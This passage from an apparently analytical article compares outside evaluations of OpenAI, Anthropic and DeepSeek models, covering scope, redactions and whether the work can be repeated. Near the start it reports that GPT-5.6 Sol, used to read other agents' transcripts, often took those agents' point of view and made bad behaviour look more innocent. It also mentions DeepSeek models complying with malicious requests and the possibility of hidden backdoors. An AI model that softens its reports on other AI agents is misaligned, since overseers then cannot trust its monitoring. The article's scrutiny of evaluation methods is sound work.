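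Using GPT-5.6 Sol posed a more specific problem, because it was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make bad behaviour look more innocent. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

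Wijk and colleagues reply that they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI, and that they checked as much as they could by hand. That justifies using AI but not relying so heavily on one model. A second model from another company could have read a sample of the same transcripts, although OpenAI would have had to either allow confidential records to be sent to a competitor's model or approve running an open-weight model on its own machines.

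The investigators also admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims. Readers might therefore trust the factual findings more than the tone, including the praise for OpenAI's cooperation. That praise has some basis, since OpenAI twice invited the team back to fix gaps it had found.

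OpenAI wrote its own account of the incident, partly based on the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see that account before publication and didn't check its claims, so neither document independently confirms the other. Nobody else can repeat the investigation, because the transcripts are private and the main model is unavailable.

### METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic

The second evaluation involved far more staff time. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from its own use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people.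 Over 11 weeks that is roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI.

METR could see test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

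Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped one planned part of the study midway, in which METR was going to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the study provides no evidence about that division.

METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed this, as ISED's guidance recommends.

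#### How firm the 1.9 is

The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models improve about as much in one year as they used to in two.

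Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

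The earlier period also matters, because a slow start makes the later acceleration look larger. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20, which is an acceleration by a factor of 2. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 14 points a year, the factor is only about 1.4 relative to the normal pace. METR lists this possibility among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

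The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore understates the uncertainty. METR's overall estimate, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, is that progress is about twice as fast, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most of the team agreed with this estimate.

AI's share of the current speed-up is even less certain. METR guesses it is about 80%. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these polls little weight. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

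#### What readers can check

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish also defended them as commercially necessary. According to ETV Bharat, he said METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions and that many of them matched his own.

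Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an exact account of what speeds up its research would be useful to competitors. But the same reason could cover almost any detailed evidence about research speed, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It could at least say where its findings depend on redacted evidence, which tells readers where that trust is needed:

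| Finding | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Released models' scores on public tests | Unreleased models' scores |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Very little | Anthropic's records, as METR read them |
| AI causes most of the current speed-up | METR's summaries of interviews and polls | METR's judgement of partly redacted evidence |
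| No major bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Very little | Redacted data and analysis |

The first row matters most. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) METR's published analysis also includes scores for unreleased models, which make a lasting change look more likely, but outsiders can't verify those scores. Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders could test that part of the argument.

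A second publication shows what METR's access made possible. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

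KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

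No outsider could have discovered this from the public version. Anthropic let METR publish the finding, although it could have redacted the private figures. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its redactions to hide unwelcome conclusions, at least here. METR notes that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions.

Outside critics have little data to work with. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't released any in comparable detail. His argument doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks, but it is a good reason not to read 1.9 as the growth in useful work.

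Thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. This resembles ISED's idea of giving trusted government bodies more information than the public gets, and it would let a second group check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

### Government tests of DeepSeek's models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the company's open-weight models. The most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

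DeepSeek had no control over the scope or publication, but the centre has interests of its own. It belongs to a government that has considered restricting Chinese models, and it has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, whose models were among those it used for comparison. Anyone who doubts the 94% can download the same version of the model and test it. If the model were closed, readers would have to judge how far these interests might have affected the result.

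A fairly small test would be enough to confirm the difference. If a second group sent 100 malicious requests and the model complied with 94, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 97%. If an American model complied with eight, its interval would run from about 4% to 15%. The 86-point difference is also far too large to be explained by software alone, since one study found a gap of ten points between two programs running the same Llama model.

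The second group should reuse any requests that are public and also write new ones. Repeating the original requests shows whether the centre ran its test correctly, but for someone deciding whether to use the model, it matters more whether the result also holds for new requests. The group should also have people read a sample of the answers, because an automatic grader may count a vague or useless reply as compliance.

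The 8% figure is harder to check where it comes from closed models, because their filters may have changed since the evaluation. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss is a better comparison for anyone who wants to repeat the work later.

The centre's results for gpt-oss suggest that DeepSeek's training caused the weakness, but repeating the test could only confirm that the weakness exists. DeepSeek may have given its models too little training to refuse, or later training may have weakened the effect. To tell which happened, researchers would need the training data and records, or would have to train comparable models both ways.

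Repeating an evaluation also can't rule out a backdoor, but with open weights, other researchers can keep looking for one with better methods years after the original test.

The same advantages apply to Epoch AI's more recent test of the open-weight GLM-5.3 with Firefox security fixes. Another group could give the same model the same fixes and see how often it turns them into working attacks. If the second group got a different result, the two groups could compare their tools, prompts and spending limits to find out why, which nobody can do with METR's redacted data. Even a matching result wouldn't show whether the model learned the skill from particular examples in its training.

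### The three evaluations compared

| Question | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Research speed at Anthropic | DeepSeek's safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions; OpenAI chose the dates | METR and Anthropic; Anthropic later dropped one part | The US government |
| Who paid? | No fee; about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI | No fee; free tokens from Anthropic | The US government |
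| What did the evaluators see? | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million channel entries and nine researchers; no access to the main model | Internal scores, training data and about 15 interviews; no use of unreleased models | The models themselves, in some tests from downloaded weights |
| For how long? | Six days over three visits | 11 weeks | No limit set by DeepSeek |
| What did the developer remove? | Most quotations of raw reasoning, some figures and background on the main model | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Nothing |
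| Who else could repeat the work? | Nobody without OpenAI's records | Nobody without Anthropic's records; outsiders can test models once released | Anyone with the hardware, for the open-weight models |
| What stays uncertain? | How the behaviour arose, and whether it was part of a wider pattern | The size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused | How training produced the weakness |
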